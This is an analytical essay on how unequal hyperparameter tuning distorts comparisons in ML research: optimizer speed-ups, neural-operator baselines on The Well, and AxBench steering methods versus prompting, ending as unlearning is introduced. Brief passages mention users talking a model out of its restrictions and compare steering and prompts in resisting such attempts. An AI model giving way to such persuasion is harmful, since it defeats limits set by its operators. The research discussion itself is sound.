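A new optimizer's measured speed-up depends on how well the researcher tuned the baseline. Suppose the baseline needs 1,500 GPU-hours with default settings and 1,100 with well-tuned ones, while the new optimizer needs 1,000. A comparison with the default settings gives a speed-up of 1.5. Tuning the baseline alone would give a speed-up of about 1.36, and the new optimizer adds a further factor of 1.1.

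Small tuning mistakes matter more here than they seem to, because the loss falls very slowly late in training. Suppose the loss is 0.50 above its lowest possible value, and this excess shrinks in proportion to *C*^(−0.3), where *C* is the compute. If a better learning rate would have reduced the excess to 0.47, the badly tuned baseline needs (0.50/0.47)^(1/0.3) ≈ 1.23 times as much compute to catch up. Better tuning alone therefore gives a speed-up of 1.23, even though few people would notice the 0.03 difference in loss on a graph.

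Counting steps can exaggerate the speed-up, because some newer optimizers do extra matrix calculations at every step. If an optimizer needs 30% fewer steps but each step takes 20% longer, its speed-up is 1.43x measured in steps but 1.19x measured in time.

Most pretraining runs lower the learning rate towards the end, and the loss drops faster while they do. Comparing a finished run of the new optimizer with a baseline run that is only halfway through its schedule is therefore unfair to the baseline. The baseline needs its own run, with a schedule that ends at the same budget.

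According to the abstract of *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), earlier papers had claimed speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models. The study tested ten optimizers with careful tuning and found smaller speed-ups, at best about 1.4 times for models with 0.1 billion weights and 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion.

If the trend continued, the new optimizers would give almost no speed-up on the largest models, but results from models of this size are weak evidence for that. The optimizers may really help larger models less. The decline might also come from tuning, because researchers can run far fewer trials on a large model and often have to reuse settings from smaller ones. If those settings transfer better for AdamW than for the new optimizers, the measured speed-up will shrink as models grow, even if the speed-up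 achievable with good tuning doesn't.

### Retuning under a 12-hour limit

A limit on training time can also determine which settings a search selects. *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues, 2026) shows this with The Well, a 15-terabyte collection of physics simulations used to train networks that predict the next state of, for instance, a fluid or a sound wave. The Well's creators published scores for four networks as examples, with little or no tuning and at most 12 hours per training run. Later papers still used those scores as baselines.

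Pincha and colleagues retuned one of the four, the TFNO. It splits a physical field into waves of different frequencies and processes only the lowest ones, so the number of frequencies it keeps is an important hyperparameter. They tried tens of configurations for each dataset and kept the 12-hour limit. Their networks' task was also harder than that of the published ones, because they were given only the current state of the simulation instead of up to four recent ones.

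The retuned TFNO had a lower error than both the published TFNO and the published FNO, a closely related model, on 15 of 17 tasks. Two of these differences are small enough that they could be noise, since each selected configuration ran only once. On the other 13 tasks, both published errors were at least 1.7 times as high as the new one, and on one task they were more than 75 times as high. A new method could have beaten the published scores by a wide margin without being better than a lightly tuned TFNO.

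Even these results depend on the time limit. Seven of the 17 runs were still improving when the 12 hours ran out. On a task about sound waves in a maze, Pincha and colleagues repeated the search with 36 hours per run.

| | 12 hours per run | 36 hours per run |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies kept | 64 | 128 |
| Width of the network | 32 | 48 |
| Learning rate | 0.002 | 0.0008 |
| Passes over the data | 17 | 38 |
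| Error | 0.0229 | 0.0049 |

The error fell by a factor of 4.7, and the search selected a larger network with a lower learning rate. Under the shorter limit, such a network gets too few updates to reach a low error, so the search does not select it. Some of the improvement may have another cause, because the selected learning rate, 0.0008, was not among the four listed for the 12-hour search. The 36-hour run was still improving when it stopped.

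The time limit affects which type of network appears to be best. The lowest published error on the maze task is about 0.016, from a convolutional network, a type that combines neighbouring points. The retuned TFNO has a higher error than this with a 12-hour limit and a much lower one with 36 hours. But the convolutional network had only 12 hours and little tuning, and it might improve just as much, so these results don't show that the TFNO is the better architecture.

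Pincha and colleagues recommend including the time limit in the claim, so that a paper reports the error after at most 12 hours under a stated search procedure rather than the performance of an architecture on The Well. Readers with 12 hours on a similar GPU can rely on such a result directly, but those with a week of computing time would have to run the search again.

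## AxBench: steering and prompting compared on 500 concepts

When a method wins with less tuning than its rivals, the inequality makes the win more convincing. This happened in AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues released in January 2025 to compare ways of making a language model work a given concept into its answers. On average, asking for the concept in a prompt beat every steering method they tested, although most of those methods had 14 tries at each concept and the prompt had one.

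### The task and the scores

Wu and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have about two and nine billion weights. They used layers 10 and 20 of the smaller model and layers 20 and 31 of the larger one. Each layer has its own list of 500 concepts, such as "terms related to apple trees". The lists come from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features with short descriptions. For every concept, a language model wrote 144 answers as training examples, half of which contain the concept.

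In the steering test, the model has to carry out an ordinary instruction, such as writing a poem, and bring in the concept as well. A second language model then judges the answer. It gives 0, 1 or 2 for how well the answer includes the concept (*c*), how well it follows the instruction (*i*) and how fluent it is (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

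If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero, so a model that writes "apple apple apple" gets no credit for mentioning apples. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. The lowest possible overall score above zero is 1, so the SAEs' average of 0.165 means that at most 16.5% of their answers scored above zero.

The two strongest alternatives to prompting were the fine-tuning methods LoRA and LoReFT. LoReFT leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns to edit a small part of its activations, only on the tokens of the prompt. The steering vectors included difference-in-means (one average activation minus another), SAE features, and a new method, ReFT-r1.

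ReFT-r1, short for rank-1 representation finetuning, learns one direction *w* per concept and uses it both to detect the concept and to steer towards it. Its detection score for a token with activation *h* is the dot product *h*·*w*, or zero if that is negative. In training, the method averages the *k* highest detection scores in the text, multiplies *w* by that average, and adds the result to the activations. It then adjusts *w* so the model is more likely to produce the example answers that contain the concept. A penalty pushes the detection scores of tokens outside the top *k* towards zero.

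The table gives the scores, averaged over the two concept lists for each model and then over all four lists.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | All four lists | Coefficients tried per concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 | none |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 | none |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 | none |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 | 14 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 | 14 |
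| SAE | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 | 14 |

Prompting's lead over LoReFT comes entirely from the larger model. The two are level on Gemma-2-2B, and prompting is ahead by 0.30 on Gemma-2-9B. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain that gap. Each concept's score lies between 0 and 2, so the standard deviation across concepts can't exceed 1, and the standard error of an average over 500 concepts can't exceed 1/√500, or about 0.045.

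The concept lists differ between the two models, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Still, prompting is the only method in the table that did much better on the larger model, probably because the larger model is better at following instructions. If so, the margin measured on one model won't necessarily hold on another.

### Fourteen coefficients against one prompt

Using a steering vector requires choosing its coefficient. If the coefficient is too small, the concept doesn't appear, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. For each concept, Wu and colleagues drew ten instructions, generated answers with each of the 14 coefficients, kept the coefficient with the best average score on five of the instructions, and reported its score on the other five.

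The final score is free of the winner's curse because it comes from instructions that were not used to choose the coefficient. But five instructions are very few for choosing among 14 coefficients. If the scores for single answers have a standard deviation of 0.8, the average of five has a standard error of 0.36. A coefficient that is truly worse than another by 0.3 would then score higher more than a quarter of the time, assuming independent errors. The steering methods were tuned, but the tuning was noisy, and using more instructions to choose the coefficient would probably have raised their scores somewhat.

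Wu and colleagues had a language model write one prompt for each concept, telling Gemma to include the concept, and put that prompt in front of each instruction. They didn't write several versions and keep the one that scored best. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, follow the same procedure and explain that prompting has no parameters to select. That describes how both papers used prompting, but both teams could have written 14 prompts for each concept and scored them on the same five instructions.

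Prompting won without a search over prompts, which makes its win more convincing. Picking the best of 14 prompts, using scores that are even slightly informative, does at least as well on average as using a single prompt. Giving prompting as many trials as the steering vectors should therefore widen its lead or leave it about the same. If ReFT-r1 had won by the same margin, it would have been unclear how much of the margin came from the method and how much from trying 14 coefficients.

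The result is also more credible because Wu and colleagues invented ReFT-r1 and had reason to want it to win, yet they reported that a one-shot prompt beat it. An accidental bias in favour of the new method would have made prompting's reported lead smaller than its true lead.

This reasoning applies only to the steering methods as Wu and colleagues tuned them, with 14 coefficients at a fixed layer. A wider search could help steering more than extra prompts would help prompting. Prompting also took some effort, because someone had to write the instruction that tells the language model how to compose a steering prompt, and any earlier drafts of that instruction count as trials too.

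Prompting can also seem an unfair baseline, as Jørgensen and Hansen note, because Google had already trained Gemma specifically to follow instructions. This hardly matters to someone who wants to control a model, since the user gets that training for free. It matters more for a scientific claim about how a model represents concepts. A model might contain an excellent direction for apple trees that nobody has found yet, and the success of a prompt about apple trees would not be evidence that the direction doesn't exist.

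LoReFT and LoRA, like prompting, had no coefficient to select. Like ReFT-r1, they learned from the training examples, which prompting did not use. With less labelled data, prompting still beat LoRA on both models and LoReFT on the larger one, and it tied with LoReFT on the smaller one. LoReFT and LoRA both scored higher than ReFT-r1, but the search over 14 coefficients can't explain why, because that search favoured ReFT-r1.

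### Settings chosen for detection

AxBench's second test measures how well a method detects whether a text contains a concept. Methods that learn a direction from examples can be evaluated on both tests. Wu and colleagues chose these methods' other hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, by how well the methods detected the ten concepts in a tuning set, which could overlap with the main lists.

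This choice favoured detection over steering, and performance on the two is only loosely related. An ordinary linear probe was among the better detectors in AxBench but had the lowest steering score, at 0.098. The direction that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it won't necessarily make a model write about that concept when added to the activations.

ReFT-r1 and the probe might therefore have steered better with settings chosen by steering score. Difference-in-means would have gained less, because it computes its vector directly from two averages, and prompting would have gained nothing. Choosing settings by detection score may have put ReFT-r1 at a disadvantage, whereas trying 14 coefficients helped it, so its gap to prompting is a less reliable comparison of the two methods than the coefficient search alone would suggest. The published scores are not enough to calculate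 the net effect. Tuning on steering scores would also have taken more compute, because each trial would need generated answers and a judge, while a detection trial only needs activations and labels.

### Layers that already had autoencoders

Wu and colleagues wanted to include SAEs, so they used only layers for which other researchers had already published them. The steering methods couldn't look for their own best layer. The scores by layer, which Wu and colleagues list in the benchmark's repository, give an idea of how much this matters:

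| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

A prompt doesn't act on a particular layer, so prompting's two scores for each model differ only because the concept lists differ. The two scores are almost equal, which suggests that the lists are about equally hard. The drop from layer 20 to layer 31 for ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means is therefore probably due mostly to the change of layer.

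Someone using ReFT-r1 in practice would pick the earlier layer in both models, which would raise its average score from 0.543 to 0.632. That is slightly above LoRA's 0.615, so the order of the two methods depends on whether the average includes the worse layers. Difference-in-means would rise from 0.239 to 0.310. Both would still be far below prompting's 0.894, but a layer that Wu and colleagues didn't test may do even better.

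LoReFT and LoRA depend less on this choice because they can edit several layers at once. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, applies them to four layers and steering vectors to one. Comparing LoReFT with ReFT-r1 is then partly a comparison between editing four layers and editing one. Later methods have narrowed the gap between steering and prompting on this benchmark, which is more evidence that the 2025 scores weren't the limit of what steering could do.

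### Labels on the SAE features

SAEs did badly in both tests, and the paper's title says that even simple baselines outperform them. Their poor result in steering is less certain than the result about prompting because of where the concepts came from.

Each concept on a list is the description of one SAE feature. A language model wrote these descriptions from texts that activate the feature, and some of them are wrong or too vague. Suppose a feature is labeled "terms related to apple trees" but activates on any mention of a garden. The prompt and the examples for ReFT-r1 will be about apple trees, but the SAE will push the model towards gardens, and the judge will give it zero for the concept. A bad label therefore lowers the SAE's score but hardly affects the other methods.

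The lists also favoured SAEs in one way, because every concept came from an SAE feature and so had at least one candidate feature. If people who had never seen the features had written the lists, some concepts would probably have had no matching feature.

Wu and colleagues concede that the SAE scores depend on the quality of the labels. They also tried to give SAEs the same help as the other methods, in a variant called SAE-A, which uses the training examples instead of the label to find the feature that best detects the concept, then steers with it. SAE-A scored 0.157, slightly below the ordinary SAE. This weakens bad labels as an explanation for the SAE scores, but the SAE could still contain better steering directions, because SAE-A chose features by how well they detect the concept rather than how well they steer.

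Two later papers report higher SAE scores after choosing features differently. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, prefer features that visibly change the model's output, and Jørgensen and Hansen match features to human-written tags. Even before Arad and colleagues filtered out any features, their SAEs scored 0.293 and 0.387 on the two layers of Gemma-2-9B, where Wu and colleagues had reported 0.191 and 0.140. So the SAE scores also depend on details of the set-up other than feature selection. One such detail is the coefficient. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used a single coefficient for all features, but Wu and colleagues chose one for each concept.

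AxBench shows that automatically labelled SAE features from a public catalogue steer poorly compared with a prompt or with vectors trained on 144 examples. A reader who plans to use such a catalogue as it stands can rely on this result, but it is much weaker evidence about what SAEs could do with well-chosen features.

### The judge

All these scores also depend on the judge. According to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), the judge tends to give longer answers higher scores. Every method has the same standard limit of 128 tokens, but a method that makes the model stop early could still lose points.

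Jørgensen and Hansen also asked a small group of Danish students to rate answers. The students were generally more generous than the judge on some scores, and there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one type of method. Some answers matched the concept but still got a concept score of zero. Such mistakes lower the absolute scores, but they would change the ranking only if they affected some methods more than others, and the trial was too small to rule that out.

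### What a prompt costs

Even if steering vectors don't control a model better than prompts, they might still be worth using because they need less memory and compute. In the essay *On representation steering* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu, AxBench's first author, argues that researchers should calculate this difference rather than assume it. Wu recommends starting with a prompting baseline and reporting the memory and compute that each method adds.

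A language model stores intermediate results for every token in its context, so a longer prompt takes up more memory. A steering prompt's share of that memory is its length divided by the length of the whole context, so a 100-token prompt in a context of 4,096 tokens takes up 2.4%. Wu estimates that a steering vector for a model with seven billion weights adds about 0.02%. The vector uses about a hundredth as much memory as the prompt, but few users would notice either amount.

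The prompt's share of memory falls as contexts get longer, though not quite as fast as the essay claims. A 400-token prompt takes up 2.4% of a 16,384-token context, while the essay says that prompts of 50 to 400 tokens take up less than 1% of the memory in contexts beyond 16,000 tokens.

The compute figures are less reliable. For a 400-token prompt in a context of 16,384 tokens, the essay gives the extra compute per generated token as 0.001% in its text and 0.06% in its table, while its formula gives about 0.11% with the stated dimensions. Those dimensions seem to describe only one of the model's many attention heads, so the real figure could be higher. It would probably still be a few per cent at most, which supports Wu's main point that steering's low compute use isn't much of an argument against a short prompt.

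These calculations leave out tuning. Choosing a coefficient with the AxBench procedure takes 14 × 5 = 70 generated and judged answers per concept, or 35,000 for 500 concepts, in addition to any training examples. A prompt written once needs none of this. The tuning could be worthwhile for a company that steers towards one concept in millions of conversations, but probably not for someone who wants a different concept every day.

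Wu does see a use for steering where prompts are easy to defeat. A user can often talk a model out of an instruction never to mention something, but a change to the activations is harder to override with words. AxBench's main test doesn't include users who try this, so a claim that steering is more robust needs a separate comparison in which someone attacks the prompt and the steering vector equally hard.

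## Steering methods reported to match or beat prompting since AxBench

Newer steering methods have come much closer to the prompt that won on AxBench, and at least two now score above it on that benchmark. Their inventors worked on the steering and mostly reused the AxBench prompt, a first attempt that nobody had tuned. Prompting's original win was more convincing because it came despite this imbalance. When steering wins, the imbalance is in its favour, so a small lead could disappear if someone put similar work into the prompt.

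### Sparse autoencoders with new labels

Jørgensen and Hansen wanted to show that AxBench had understated how well SAEs work. They used Gemma-2-9B and replaced the catalogue's automatic feature descriptions with tags that users had given their own posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" in the sports forum.

Their procedure uses each feature as a probe for tags. A feature predicts a tag for a post if the share of the post's tokens on which it is active exceeds a threshold. The procedure scores each feature-tag pair by combining how often the prediction is right with how many of the tagged posts it finds. It then drops rare tags, drops features with little direct effect on the model's output, and keeps the 50 best pairs.

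For each pair, Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 coefficients and generated answers to 20 instructions with each. They chose the coefficient using three quarters of the instructions, scored it on the rest, and averaged over many such splits. Each choice therefore used 15 answers per coefficient, compared with five in AxBench. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error of a coefficient's mean score falls from 0.36 to 0.21.

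With tags from several forums, the SAEs scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but still below prompting. The features, labels and coefficient search had all changed, and a few extra comparisons help separate their effects.

The coefficient search probably contributed little. AxBench had already chosen one coefficient per concept, and when Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with the old catalogue labels, they got roughly AxBench's SAE score. That test appears to have used the new coefficient search, and if it did, better coefficients alone don't raise the SAE score much.

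Feature selection mattered more. When Jørgensen and Hansen used the old labels for both groups, the features their procedure had picked steered better than random features, even without the filter for effect on the output.

The new labels also made the task easier. Prompting scored clearly higher with the tags than with the catalogue labels, possibly because the model interprets simple labels more accurately. It is easier to write a poem that includes baseball than one that includes the AxBench concept "terms associated with medical or scientific specifics".

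This undermines the comparison with LoRA, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's harder concepts and Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on the tags. Since the tags helped prompting, they would probably have helped LoRA too. The comparison with prompting is sounder, because both methods had the same tags and instructions, and prompting scored higher with one prompt per tag. The two methods scored nearly the same on including the concept, so most of the SAEs' remaining deficit must be in following the instruction or in fluency.

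Keeping only the 50 best pairs also changes what the results measure. AxBench starts from a list of concepts and counts every failure, as a user with a particular concept in mind would, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen start from tags that some feature already matches well. Their results are good evidence that an SAE contains features that steer well and that human labels help to find them, but much weaker evidence that it will contain a good feature for whatever concept a user wants.

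### Training on pairs of answers

Wu and colleagues followed AxBench with Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), which changes the training objective. RePS uses 72 pairs of answers per concept. Both answers in a pair respond to the same instruction, but only one includes the concept. Training makes the answer with the concept more likely, relative to the other, while the steering vector is active. It also makes the answer without the concept more likely when the concept's direction is removed from the model's activations.

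RePS also draws a random coefficient at each training step, so the vector is trained to work at several strengths. This made training more stable, and it could have given RePS an advantage over older training methods that had nothing to do with its use of pairs. Wu and colleagues avoided that by also using random coefficients with the older objective from AxBench.

"Improved Representation Steering for Language Models" claims only that RePS narrows the gap to prompting. On the larger Gemma-2 model, a RePS vector at layer 20 scored 0.892, compared with 0.630 for ReFT-r1 at the same layer and 1.075 for prompting. RePS therefore removed more than half of the gap between ReFT-r1 and prompting.

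Wu and colleagues also tested steering to keep a concept out of the model's answers. They report that interventions trained with RePS withstood attacks in which the user tries to talk the model out of its restriction, while a prompt with the same purpose often failed. The size of this advantage depends on how much work went into the defensive prompt.

### Steering that imitates a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, began by measuring how a prompt changes a model's activations. They ran the model on the same answer twice, with and without a steering prompt, and subtracted the activations. The difference was large at the ends of sentences and where the answer could turn towards the requested trait, and small elsewhere. An ordinary steering vector, by contrast, changes the activations by the same amount at every token.

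Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), replaces the activation *h* with

*h* + α · max(0, *h*·*u* + *b*) · *w*

Here *w* is the steering vector and α is the overall coefficient. The vector *u* and the number *b* determine the steering strength at each token. Training adjusts *w*, *u* and *b* until the activations resemble those the prompt produces. The most successful version on AxBench does this at every layer.

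Heyman and Vandeputte compared it with earlier methods on AxBench's two layer-20 concept lists. HyperSteer, a 2025 method, uses a second network to produce the intervention from the user's instruction and a description of the concept.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| RePS, vector at one layer | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| RePS, LoReFT at four layers | 0.805 | 0.757 |
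| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| PSR, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The prompting scores come from AxBench, but the set-ups seem to match. One of Heyman and Vandeputte's own baselines is almost the same method as ReFT-r1, and it scored 0.504 and 0.633, while ReFT-r1 scored 0.509 and 0.630 in AxBench. In their breakdown of the scores by criterion, prompting also scores 0.720 and 1.054, close to the AxBench figures.

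PSR beats prompting by 0.14 on the smaller model and by 0.045 on the larger one. The 0.045 lead could be noise, since the standard error of an average over 500 concepts can be that large. The 0.14 lead is probably real, but the separate scores suggest that it comes from tuning as well as the method.

| Score out of 2 | 2B, prompting | 2B, PSR | 9B, prompting | 9B, PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the concept | 0.72 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.20 |
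| Relevant to the instruction | 1.76 | 1.43 | 1.86 | 1.74 |
| Fluent | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.10 |

PSR gets more of the concept into the answer but makes the answer less relevant. The coefficient, which the AxBench procedure selects by overall score, controls this trade-off. A prompt's wording can control it too, since "mention apple trees in every sentence" is more forceful than "include apple trees", but nobody tested prompts of varying forcefulness. The prompt's weak point on the smaller model was its concept score, which more forceful wording might well have raised.

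Heyman and Vandeputte also tuned PSR's training objective on AxBench, switching off one term because it lowered the scores there. Tuning the prompt wouldn't necessarily reverse the ranking, because PSR learns by imitating a prompt and a better one could improve it too.

A second experiment compared how strongly steered and prompted answers expressed personality traits, after the steering coefficient was adjusted until both were equally coherent. All-layer PSR scored 92.5 against 91.5 for prompting on Llama-3.2-3B, 96.4 against 95.7 on Llama-3.1-8B, and 83.9 against 71.6 on Qwen2.5-7B. Matching coherence is a fairer way to set the coefficient than maximising a combined score, and with it PSR has a substantial lead only on Qwen2.5-7B.

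On IFEval, a test of formatting instructions such as "answer in three sections", they fixed the coefficient at 1 instead of tuning it. Gemma-2-9B followed 71.9% of the instructions with the best PSR version and 85.7% with prompting. Part of this gap isn't due to the lack of tuning, because five of the 12 types of instruction contain a detail, such as the number of sections, that one fixed vector can't express. Combining a prompt with single-layer PSR raised the figure to 93.1%, so someone who controls both the prompt and the activations may not need to choose between prompting and steering.

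### A test with fixed settings

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) addresses another weakness of simple steering vectors. If most training texts about dogs are also short stories, the difference between their average activation and that of other texts partly represents "short story" as well as "dog", and steering with it pushes the model toward both.

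Their method, CCS, first averages the activations for each concept and then averages those averages. The displacement δ of the target concept from this overall centre is the raw steering vector. CCS then computes the matrix

*A* = *S*(target) − *r* × average *S*(other concepts)

where each *S* describes how far a concept's activations spread from the centre in every direction. The top *k* eigenvectors of *A* are the directions in which the target spreads widely and the other concepts, on average, do not. CCS keeps only the part of δ that lies in these directions.

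Difference-in-means has only a coefficient to tune, while CCS also has *k* and *r*, and Xenos and colleagues chose all three separately for each concept. They fixed the layer for each model and tried 11 coefficients. The winning settings they list for AxBench include six values of *k* and 14 of *r*. If they searched the full grid for every concept, they tried at least 6 × 14 × 11 = 924 combinations for CCS, compared with 11 for difference-in-means.

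They also report scores with *k* = 32 and *r* = 1 for every concept, which leaves CCS with the same 11 coefficients as difference-in-means. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Test | Prompting | Difference-in-means | CCS, fixed *k* and *r* | CCS, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench (0 to 2) | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| TruthfulQA (0 to 100) | 71.9 | 84.8 | 89.3 | 92.2 |
| Personality traits (0 to 100) | 70.4 | 77.2 | 76.5 | 82.4 |
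| Emotions (0 to 100) | 76.7 | 78.9 | 88.7 | 89.4 |

On AxBench, CCS leads difference-in-means by 0.36 when tuned and by 0.22 with fixed settings, so nearly 40% of the lead comes from tuning *k* and *r*. On personality traits the whole lead comes from tuning, because CCS with fixed settings scores slightly below difference-in-means. On emotions, tuning hardly matters. Across three models and four tests, CCS with fixed settings beat all six other steering methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and test, so most of its advantage over them doesn't come from searching over more settings.

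Tuning *k* and *r* can also change whether steering beats prompting. For Qwen3-8B on personality traits, CCS scored 84.2 with fixed settings and 86.3 with tuned ones, while prompting scored 85.8.

This check covers only two of the three settings. Xenos and colleagues still chose the best of 11 coefficients without cross-validation, though with about 90 to 100 questions per personality trait, luck can't have added much to the score. The larger advantage is again control over strength. On personality traits and emotions, the reported score is the strongest effect among coefficients that keep fluency and relevance at 85 out of 100 or better. Steering can be strengthened up to that limit, whereas the prompt's strength is set by its wording. When Xenos and colleagues raised the limit to 90, CCS's average improvement over the unsteered model on personality traits fell from 29% to 17%.

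### A prompt that made the answers worse

The prompt in these tests was a short template like "Focus on incorporating {concept} throughout your responses". It did well on AxBench, where the concepts are mostly topics, but it seems a poor fit for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Gemma scored 79.5 on TruthfulQA without steering and 71.9 with the prompt. Anyone who had tried the prompt on a few dozen questions would have rewritten or dropped it, and dropping it would have raised the baseline by 7.6 points.

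On Gemma, even difference-in-means beat the prompt on three of the four tests. In Heyman and Vandeputte's personality experiment, where the prompt instructions were written for each trait, prompting scored 91.5 and difference-in-means 28.9 at equal coherence on Llama-3.2-3B. The two results aren't directly comparable because the traits, models and scoring differ, but such a large reversal suggests that prompt quality matters a great deal.

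Xenos and colleagues also had 23 people rate 296 answers. The raters ranked the methods in the same order as the automatic judge, which supports the comparison among steering methods. None of the answers came from prompting, so the ratings don't test whether CCS beats a prompt.

Long conversations are a more promising case for steering. Over 20 turns with Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that were fluent and included the concept fell from 91% to 71% with a system prompt and from 93% to 80% with CCS. The final figures average the last three turns of 30 conversations, or 90 replies per method. Even if all 90 were independent, the standard error of the nine-point difference would be over six points. CCS is also applied at every token, while the system prompt appears only once, at the start. Repeating the instruction every few turns would be a natural baseline and would add only a few tokens.

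The limit on answer length is less clear. Xenos and colleagues give 300 tokens in their general settings but 128, the same as AxBench, when they describe the human study. Judges can favour longer answers, so it is safer to compare the scores Xenos and colleagues report with one another than with AxBench's.

### What a layer sweep costs

None of the steering results above came from a full search over layers. Jørgensen and Hansen picked layer 17 arbitrarily and layer 32 early in their experiments. For their single-layer methods, Heyman and Vandeputte mostly reused layers that earlier papers had found best for older steering methods, which if anything helps those older methods. A full search could raise some steering scores, but it would take a lot of compute.

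Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, measured this with difference-in-means on three models and five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination. For each behaviour and model, they tried 22 layers with five coefficients each, or 110 steered runs. With 32 validation questions for open-ended answers, that means generating and judging 3,520 answers.

Their shortcut ranks the layers before any steering. It projects the training activations onto the steering direction and measures how well the examples with and without the behaviour separate:

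*d*′ = |mean(with) − mean(without)| / √(½ (var(with) + var(without)))

A high *d*′ means the two groups are far apart compared with the spread within each. Building the steering vector already requires these activations, so the ranking adds almost no computation. Steering only at the layer with the highest *d*′ takes five runs, and trying the top three layers takes 15.

On multiple-choice questions, the top layer kept a median of 83% of the full sweep's improvement, and the best of the top three kept 97%. For open-ended answers, the top three kept a median of 90% to 100%, depending on which tokens the steering vector came from.

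Some failures are not visible in the medians. For hallucination on Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised the multiple-choice score from 0.36 to 0.80 at the best layer, but only to 0.48 at the top-ranked layer and 0.66 with the top three. For sycophancy on the same model, the shortcut lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.82, while the full sweep raised it to 0.88. Each score comes from 50 test questions, so a difference of 0.02 to 0.04 is one or two answers. The larger shortfall for hallucination appears on all three models when only the top-ranked layer is used.

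A team that uses this shortcut for a new steering method should give older steering methods a layer search too, because the best layer for difference-in-means may not be the best for CCS or PSR.

### An equal search for the prompt

If a steering vector gets 110 runs, the prompt could get 110 candidate wordings, each scored on the same validation questions. A language model could write them cheaply, since nearly all of the cost is in generating and judging the answers. The prompts in AxBench and two of the later papers had much smaller budgets than the steering methods:

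| Comparison | Steering search per concept | Prompt effort | Equal search over prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench | 14 coefficients, 5 answers each | one prompt per concept | 14 prompts, 5 answers each |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | 20 coefficients, 20 answers each | one prompt per tag | 20 prompts, 20 answers each |
| Xenos and colleagues, on AxBench | 11 coefficients with fixed *k* and *r*, 10 answers each | one template for all concepts | 11 prompts, 10 answers each |

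None of these three comparisons included a search over prompts or an automatic prompt optimizer such as DSPy. Neither did Heyman and Vandeputte's comparison on AxBench, which uses AxBench's prompting scores.

Trying 20 steering coefficients and 20 prompts can still leave prompting less thoroughly tuned, because 20 coefficients from weak to strong cover nearly the full range of what a coefficient can do, while 20 paraphrases of one sentence cover very little of what a prompt can do. A useful set of candidate prompts would vary how insistent the prompt is, whether it includes an example, and whether it comes before or after the user's instruction.

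Prompts partly make up for this because one template can serve every concept, so a researcher can pool answers across concepts to evaluate it. A good coefficient for one concept may be wrong for another, so each concept needs its own search, with only a few answers per candidate. The 35,000 answers that AxBench's coefficient search used for a list of 500 concepts would be enough to test 110 templates with about 318 answers each.

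Picking the best of 110 templates would raise the prompting score by about 0.09 over an average template, if the templates' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the scores of single answers have a standard deviation of 0.8. The noise in a template's average over 318 answers is then 0.8/√318 ≈ 0.045, so the measured averages have a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.045²) ≈ 0.067. The best of 110 is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, an apparent gain of 0.17. A fraction 0.05²/0.067² ≈ 0.55 of that gain would remain on new data, which gives the real gain of about 0.09.

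That gain would be twice PSR's lead over prompting on the larger Gemma model and about two thirds of its lead on the smaller one. If the true standard deviation were 0.02 instead of 0.05, the gain would be only about 0.02, and PSR would stay ahead on both models. Scoring even ten quite different templates on a few hundred answers each would give a rough estimate of the real spread.

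## Unlearning methods, where the tuning target decides the ranking

The steering comparisons used a single score that combined a judge's criteria, so researchers could tune every method towards it. Unlearning research has no such agreed score. Unlearning means removing some of what a model has learned, such as facts about a private person or instructions for making a toxin, while leaving everything else intact. These two aims conflict, so whoever tunes the methods has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and that decision can move a method from first place to last.

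Unlearning methods adjust a finished model to remove the influence of unwanted data while preserving the rest of what it learned. Retraining the model without that data would achieve both aims, but it would take far too much compute for a large model. Unlearning methods use a forget set, which contains the material to remove, and usually a retain set, which contains material to keep.

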